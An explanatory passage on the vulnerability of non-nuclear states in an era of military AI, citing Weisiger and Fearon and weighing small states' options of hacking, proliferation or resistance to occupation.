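### States without nuclear protection

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a few dozen others, including Japan, South Korea and most of NATO, have an ally that has promised to protect them with its nuclear weapons. That leaves roughly 150 countries with no nuclear protection.

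A great power could attack one of these countries without risking its own cities. Weisiger expects armies that use AI well in conventional war to keep widening their lead over those that do not. Fearon compares AI with the drones that helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and thinks the first states to use it well may be able to seize territory from opponents without nuclear weapons. Like Weisiger, he expects AI to strengthen defenders once both sides have it, but that would do little to help a country without it.

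The other options are also weaker for a small state. It could hack a data centre, but it would have no way to deter the great power's retaliation. It could try to build a nuclear weapon, but it would risk being attacked before the weapon was ready. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

The remaining option for a state that is falling behind is to make itself hard to conquer and even harder to occupy. Nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam and Afghanistan. But the Taliban lost power within about two months of the US attack in 2001 and needed twenty years to regain it.
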